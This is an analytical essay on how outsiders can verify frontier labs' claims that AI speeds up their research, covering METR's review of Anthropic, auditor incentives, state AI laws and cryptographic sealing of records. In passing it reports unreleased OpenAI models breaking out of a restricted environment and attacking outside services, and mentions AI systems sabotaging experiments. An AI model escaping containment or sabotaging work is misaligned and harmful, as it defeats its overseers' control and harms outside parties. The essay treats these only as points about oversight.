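METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an outside examination of a developer's research acceleration, though METR doesn't present it as an engagement under accounting standards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of its speedup, and forecasts for a future model.

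The team used records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes. An examiner giving reasonable assurance on the benchmark scores would probably have rerun some of the tests.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. By this measure, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

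The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its other choices, such as the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With criteria this unreliable, competent people could use the same data to report that progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled.

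Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress at the time. For example, if the index recently rose 28.5 points in a year, that would be 1.9 times an apparent earlier pace of 15 points a year, but only 1.4 times a true pace of 20. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 may be the better guide.

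METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It based this judgment on redacted evidence as well as the index, and most but not all of the team agreed. METR adds that it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

### How much of it was AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This is a share of the *increase* in speed, and most of the progress could still have happened without AI. If we apply it to the 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic without AI would have been improving its models at about 1.18 times the old rate. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.6, or by only 1.3 if we use the lower estimate of 1.4. These figures are rough because METR's guess concerns the situation in October 2026 and the index compares longer periods.

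Attributing the acceleration to AI partly depends on ruling out other causes. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, while another described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

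METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon. The acceleration that METR measured therefore came mainly from AI helping people, as far as the public evidence shows.

In informal Slack emoji polls in October, staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the figure is surprisingly close to her own rough estimate of the uplift needed for a sustained doubling in the pace of capabilities improvement. Under Greenblatt's formula, which makes less allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a true twelvefold uplift would make capabilities improve about three times as fast, the top of METR's range. Like METR's own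 survey of technical workers, the polls may have measured speed on the tasks people now choose to do. If so, the agreement with Cotra's estimate is a coincidence.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed most of the best evidence under a right to redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose this and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing details on bottlenecks matter because METR concluded that it saw no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, and readers can't examine the analysis behind that conclusion.

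Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either, but readers can rely on an audit because they know what rules the company followed and roughly how auditors check them. METR had no standard procedure to cite, so readers had to rely on its reasoning instead, and part of that reasoning was redacted.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions, arguing that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also acknowledged the redactions made the work harder to check. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

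The reason is plausible for training metrics and estimates of algorithmic progress, but an examiner needs the same information to separate AI's contribution from other causes. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already named compute and training information as too sensitive to publish. Any developer that takes this view will withhold much of the evidence that a speedup estimate depends on.

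Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. Accountants call this a limitation of scope and would normally have to disclose it, as METR did. It does not obviously affect the 1.9 figure, which comes from benchmark scores, but it could affect the 80% figure. If Anthropic had moved experimental computing power from safety work to capabilities, models might have improved faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this.

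### What readers learned from METR

The headline number added little information. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's own earlier estimate, in the system card for a Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to about 1.9. A press release announcing "about twice as fast" would have given readers nearly the same figure.

Readers would have had less reason to believe the figure if it had come only from the company. Suppose a reader thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2. A company preparing to sell shares might say "about 2" in either case, so she learns nothing from its claim. If an outside team with no stake in the answer picks the right figure three times out of four, its report of 2 raises her confidence in that figure from 50% to 75%. METR may have leanings, since it exists to inform the public about AI risks, but its team had not expected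 to find much acceleration.

METR also published details that a company would have had little reason to include, such as the 1.1 and 1.4 figures, the disagreement within the team, and the researcher who credited hiring. It contradicted Anthropic too, finding that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Making that finding required access to the private version.

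Readers learned much less about AI's share. They know that a small team saw the data, guessed that the share was 80%, and was quite unsure. This is more than readers could have inferred from Anthropic's logs or surveys, but they can't check the team's argument for mistakes because they haven't seen it.

Readers reacted very differently to the document. Cotra, who works at METR, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz was less surprised. He praised Anthropic for allowing the study but wanted fewer redactions, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could get the evidence to people who don't depend on Anthropic's permission, without necessarily giving it to rivals.

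### Why a certifier may reveal little

METR took no payment, but a commercial certifier earns its fees from the companies it examines, which can affect how much it reveals even if it never lies. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without competitors may profit most by publishing almost nothing.

In a variant of the earlier example, none of the four developers with speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can prove its figure alone, but a certifier can measure each figure exactly. The certifier announces in advance what it will publish and what it will charge. A developer gains $1 million for each additional point in the investor's estimate of its speedup.

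If the certifier publishes exact figures, it can earn at most $3 million, by charging either the developers at 3 and 4 $1.5 million each or the top three $1 million each. Suppose it instead sells a certificate stating only that it has examined the developer. If all four buy one, the investor learns nothing from the certificates and estimates 2.5 for each developer. But if she assumes that any developer without a certificate is at 1, a developer that doesn't buy one lowers her estimate of it by 1.5 points. All four will therefore pay just under $1.5 million each, and the certifier will earn almost $6 million.

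Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If a rival offered to publish exact figures for $500,000, the developer at 4 would switch at once. The investor would then lower their estimate of the developers that kept the empty certificate, so the developer at 3 would switch too, and unraveling would begin.

Lizzeri's certifier is honest and skilled, and investors in the example are right on average. Even under these conditions, every developer could end up paying to say "an independent auditor has examined our research metrics" without anyone learning anything from it. The mere fact of an audit therefore deserves little weight compared with the auditor's conclusion and criteria.

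### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors may also misreport results to keep a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%.

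The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the auditors' situation in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so that the plant no longer chose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other engineers measure a random sample of the same pollution sources again.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

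Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. Because the researchers made most of the changes together, their separate effects are unknown.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR shares some weaknesses of the old Gujarat system. Anthropic chose its examiner, could decline individual requests and could withdraw access. METR received no fee, though it did receive free tokens, which it mostly used to analyze the data. It could still lose access to AI companies. It has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and uses the access and tokens they provide in its other research. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

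METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during this work, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contribution. Such disclosures help readers judge the work, but an accounting firm would probably have had to take the person off the project.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

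Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's November reports are some evidence against it. An examiner afraid of offending Anthropic would be unlikely to say publicly, weeks before a planned share sale, that the company had understated its acceleration and removed most of the best evidence. But investors may have liked the main finding. The reports don't show what METR would do with a result that made Anthropic look bad to every audience, such as evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores were inflated.

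Gujarat's remedies would be fairly easy to copy in part. A government agency or an industry fund could assign the evaluators, and a second team could repeat a random part of each assessment. The engineers in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney and measure the smoke. A second team at Anthropic could similarly recalculate the 1.9, but revisiting the 80% would produce another judgment, and a difference between the two judgments would not show that either team had been dishonest.

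### The auditors promised under the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Auditors could learn how each company works before anyone agrees on criteria, but they could not reach a conclusion until there is a standard for comparison.

An audit of safety practices would examine whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. It wouldn't normally cover figures in the company's essays, so Anthropic's eightfold rise in code and OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would probably fall outside it. An audit could still involve speedup claims indirectly. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for accelerated progress, and an auditor checking compliance would have to ask how the company decided whether it had crossed that threshold.

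An auditor checks a company's claim against criteria, while an evaluator such as METR forms its own view and can choose questions the company never addressed. A company could probably meet the pledge with either. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not commit signatories to having their speedup figures examined.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the METR team has six members, who have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over whether METR publishes its risk analysis. The November assessment showed, however, that a company can give up that veto and still decide how much of the evidence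 becomes public.

Anthropic says its evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models and hold no equity in the company they examine. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, which is the problem Gujarat's reform addressed.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which reflect how deeply auditors look and how much they take on trust, whereas the accountants' two levels describe how confident an examiner is. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels they rely less on the company's word, and at the highest they verify its claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced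 developers.

The proposal covers safety and security, but one can also apply its scale to speedup figures. METR had unusually deep access, but its work lasted eleven weeks and relied on records that Anthropic supplied. METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had tried to mislead it, for example by leaving out some older models' best scores to make recent progress look faster. An auditor at the top of the scale would watch the company run the tests and keep her own copies of the results.

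This would remove most doubts about whether the scores were genuine and complete. It wouldn't settle whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 or 1.9, because METR got both figures from data that no one suspected were false.

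## Standard metrics, penalties for false statements and sealed records

METR could get both 1.4 and 1.9 from undisputed data partly because nobody had agreed which models to count. A standard metric would settle such choices in advance, and readers would know which figures a developer ought to have. Penalties discourage lying, and sealed records make honest disclosure easier. Unraveling needs all of these things, as well as evidence. None of these measures can show how fast a lab would have gone without AI, so they mostly improve the proxies.

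### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and the consequences. Several concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The table gives the paper's ratings for the eight metrics most directly related to research speed.

| Metric | Feasibility | Commercial or other sensitivity |
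|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff's estimates of their own speedup | High | Low |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
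| How a company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate |

Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful, because Kwa's calculation depends on how much of it goes to coding. AI software would sort what was on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's output. It would miss time spent thinking away from the desk, and staff might not want to be monitored.

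Data on computing's share of research spending is easier to collect, since companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes. But the share can rise even when AI does no more of the research. If a lab spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, computing's share is 75%. Spending another $4 billion on a bigger training run raises it to 83%.

Chan and colleagues want companies to collect most of the metrics. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, and could design surveys and time-tracking software. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

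The paper acknowledges that outsiders would have trouble verifying what companies collect, and that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Companies might also define the categories differently. Even accurate figures could mislead. If AI did almost everything but research was still held up while people chose its direction, the metrics would show a lot of automation even though research had sped up little. If AI then took over that last task, research could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

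### When a missing figure stands out

A developer that publishes no figure today can plausibly say it never measured one. Suppose four developers would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some metric, each wants to look fast, and each can prove its score if it has measured it. An investor thinks each developer has a 50% chance of having measured its score. The developers that would score 3 and 4 publish if they have measured. The investor then estimates 2.17 for a silent developer, because it might be one that would score 3 or 4 but never measured. The developer that would score 2 therefore looks faster if it stays silent.

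If the metric is standard and easy to collect, the investor might think there is a 90% chance that a developer has measured it. Her estimate for a developer that publishes nothing then falls to 1.46, so the developer with a result of 2 publishes too.

It therefore makes sense to start with figures that every company must already have. A developer could plausibly say it had never run a randomized trial, but not that it didn't know what it spent on computing. A common form would also help readers notice omissions, because few people will remember to ask about missing measures when each company picks its own.

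The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants companies to publish much more about automated research, including changes in staffing, how often people review AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far internal models are ahead of released ones. IFP argues that the leading companies already know most of the general technical information, and that the public interest in company-level figures outweighs the commercial harm. But it does not want the law to require these figures, and would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave.

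OpenAI wants a mandate to also cover developers' progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would have companies publish reports on this progress with trade secrets removed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would develop the measurements and certify assessors to check the companies' figures. The assessors would report to CAISI, so the public might not see the figures they had checked.

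Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, repeated OpenAI's case for a mandate in September and urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. A mandate is attractive to a company that already publishes its figures, because publishing alone helps its rivals, while a common rule would let it see their figures too.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint presents its obligations as a list, when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. One of the institute's examples is comparable reports, which companies can't write until somebody has defined the measures. The blueprint leaves that to CAISI. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for its work.

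Protecting companies' secrets also makes it harder for outsiders to draw conclusions from what a company leaves out. If companies report their use of computing power to a government in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggest, the government will know which companies left a line blank, but investors and the public won't. An industry total would hide the omission from them completely.

### What California and New York prohibit

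California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of the largest models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

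The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

The rewritten version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains almost the same prohibition. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It applies to developers that make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so being based in California doesn't exempt a company. Illinois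 has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

Most speedup claims probably fall outside these prohibitions because they are about productivity. Examples are "Our engineers merge eight times as much code" and a claim to investors that AI has doubled the pace of research. If the claim to investors were false and the share price later collapsed, the loss would not count as damage under SB 53.

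A company that understates acceleration is more exposed to penalties for false statements. If a developer writes that the catastrophic risk from its models is very low because AI has barely sped up its research, while its own estimates show a doubling, it has made a statement about catastrophic risk. Falsely denying that it had crossed an acceleration threshold could also count as misleading people about its framework, but only if the threshold is in the framework it publishes under the law, which may be a different document from its voluntary safety policy.

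The state laws therefore mainly discourage developers from understating acceleration, while securities law mainly discourages them from overstating it to investors. Neither does much about honest mistakes, and a company could defend a wide range of estimates as reasonable.

The fines are also small. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the fine. Late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A company might worry more about state lawyers reading its internal estimates than about the fine.

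### Internal use and the attraction of silence

Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and must send summaries of any assessments of that risk to a state office, normally every three months. The public can't see these summaries. IFP points out that neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, so a developer could comply without giving anyone a speedup figure.

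Internal use may become more important as a source of evidence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal was that release would help competitors. Some interviewees thought the news would get out anyway through leaks and a culture of boasting. Almost all 25 favored more transparency.

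The state laws can fail to cover even dramatic internal events. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted environment and attacked outside services. SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One reason is that the law counts a loss of control as reportable only if it results in death or injury.

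A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, objects that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law limits this silence by requiring reports, but the objection is a good one for speedup figures, which companies can leave out. A ban on false statements brings the market closer to the condition that speakers cannot lie, but it also gives honest developers another innocent reason to say nothing.

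Readers also cannot directly tell whether a company is obeying the rules. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares disclosure rules like these to a law requiring Walmart to publish its income without providing for audits. Congress may add federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 but not yet law, would require companies to give the Commerce Department confidential summaries about internal use. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to matter well beyond the state.

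### What whistleblowers add

A penalty deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie, and employees are often the only people who could. Suppose twenty people can see the true figure in a company's logs, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting the company if it publishes a false one. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64%. If fear of being fired cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to 18%.

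SB 53 forbids retaliation against some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people within the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed them, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and contractors lost their protection, according to the Assembly's analysis. An engineer who knew that a published code count was false would probably not qualify, and might have to rely on general whistleblower laws, such as the federal protections for people who report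 securities fraud. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

Whistleblowers can expose an invented number, but they are less useful when nobody knows the right one. Greenblatt thought many Anthropic employees would privately estimate their speedup at well below fourfold, but an employee who agreed with him would be reporting a difference of opinion rather than a false statement.

### Sealing a figure now and showing it later

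Both state laws let companies redact trade secrets from published documents but require them to keep the full versions for five years. Without cryptographic proof, an investigator who asked for a full version in 2030 would have to trust that nobody had edited it.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. With the widely used function SHA-256, the string is 64 characters long. Anyone with the file can calculate its fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. A company that publishes a fingerprint therefore commits itself to the file without showing it. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram, which he solved in print two years later.

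Suppose that at the end of January 2027 a developer puts the month's figures in a file, including merged code per engineer, agent-workdays per human workday, experiments launched and the percentage of computing power used by internal agents. It adds its definitions and a long random number, then publishes the file's fingerprint. It repeats this every month. In January 2028 it publishes the file from a year earlier, and anyone can check that the file matches its fingerprint. If someone had changed 3.1 agent-workdays to 3.4 in the meantime, or redefined "engineer", the fingerprint would be completely different.

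A secret random number of 80 digits stops rivals from guessing the file's contents, because it creates too many combinations to search. Without it, a file with just four figures, each with 1,000 possible values, would have a trillion combinations, and a graphics chip that tested ten billion a second would get through them in less than two minutes.

When the file comes out, rivals learn how the developer was using its computing power a year ago, which is less useful to them than knowing how it is used now. Sealing the figures therefore lets the developer show evidence while giving away less to rivals. It also proves that the developer has a file to show, so if the developer later refused to open it, readers would have good reason to suspect that the contents were embarrassing. The developer could rule out a refusal in advance by leaving a copy with a trustee who would publish it on the due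 date.

A developer could seal ten versions of January's file and later open the most convenient one, so the rules should count only one fingerprint a month, published in an agreed place.

A fingerprint can also help when a company wants to look fast to investors and slow to regulators. If both groups received the file in confidence, each could check it against the public fingerprint, and they would know that they had seen the same figures.

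A developer can also seal its raw logs. It takes the fingerprint of each entry and keeps combining the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. The developer can then prove that a log of a million entries contained a given entry by showing that entry and about twenty fingerprints. After the developer had sealed the log, an auditor could choose 200 entries at random and compare them with the actual code. If 1% of the entries were false and she could recognize a false one, she would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. To find work that the developer had left out of the log, she would have to start from the code and look for the matching entries.

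The disadvantage of sealing records is that the public learns their contents late. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level in about two quarters, so a year-old figure could be badly out of date. With a shorter delay, the public would get more useful figures, but rivals would also learn more.

### Proving a calculation

A fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed, but not how the developer arrived at the numbers in it. Anthropic's FlashProve is meant for *provable inference*, in which a developer commits to a model with a fingerprint and then proves that this model produced a particular output from a given input. Some methods let outsiders check the proof without seeing the model.

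OpenAI could in principle use such a method for its pretraining losses. It would seal each base model and the test code, then prove that running the model on that code gave a loss of 0.76. Outsiders would still not know whether the test code had been in the training data, or whether OpenAI had tried five test sets and published the one with the most impressive curve. Such proofs have also usually taken far more computing power than the calculation they verify.

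Secure hardware is usually cheaper to use. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement that it ran a certain program. Readers have to trust the chip's maker, and security researchers have extracted keys from several such products. IFP recommends that CAISI and industry build prototypes and test hardware, and eventually a fully verifiable data center, so these methods are not yet ready for routine use across a whole lab.

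Even perfect secure chips and cryptographic proofs could not show that a record was true when someone entered it. Secure chips could measure how long OpenAI's agents run, because the agents run on the chips, but not how many hours its staff work. A cryptographic proof could show that the median of 130 sealed survey answers was four without revealing anyone's answer, but the answers would still be guesses.

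### The main proxies compared

Many of the easiest figures to check are poor guides to research speed, and better guides tend to require more judgment or reveal more to competitors. The ratings below are rough judgments that assume an outsider has access to the relevant records. The last column follows Chan and colleagues where they rate the same measure.

| Proxy | How checkable | How closely it tracks research speed | How easy to game | What rivals learn |
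|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of speedup | Answers: high; accuracy: low | Weak to moderate | Easy, through wording and choice of staff | Little |
| Merged code per engineer | High | Weak without data on time use and the value of the code | Easy | Little |
| AI's share of code | Moderate, because authorship is often unclear | Very weak | Easy | Little |
| Agent-workdays and tokens | High | Weak | Very easy | Some |
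| Agents' success rates | Low to moderate, because experts must grade the work | Moderate | Fairly easy, through choice of tasks | Some |
| Experiments per researcher | High | Weak to moderate | Easy, by splitting experiments | Some |
| Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Weak alone, but needed to interpret code counts | Moderately easy | Some |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Weak | Fairly hard | A moderate amount |
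| Division of computing power | Moderate to high | Weak to moderate | Moderately easy, through categories | A lot |
| Benchmark scores of released models | High, even without the company's help | Moderate, but late and affected by computing power and data | Moderately easy, by training for the tests | Little |
| Pretraining loss | High only with access to the model and test data | Moderate, for one stage of training | Moderately easy, through choice of test data | A lot |
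| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Moderate | Moderate to close, though better data also lowers it | Moderately easy, through choice of test | Some |
| Randomized trials on research tasks | High if an outsider runs them | Close for the tasks tested, weaker for the whole lab | Fairly hard | Some |
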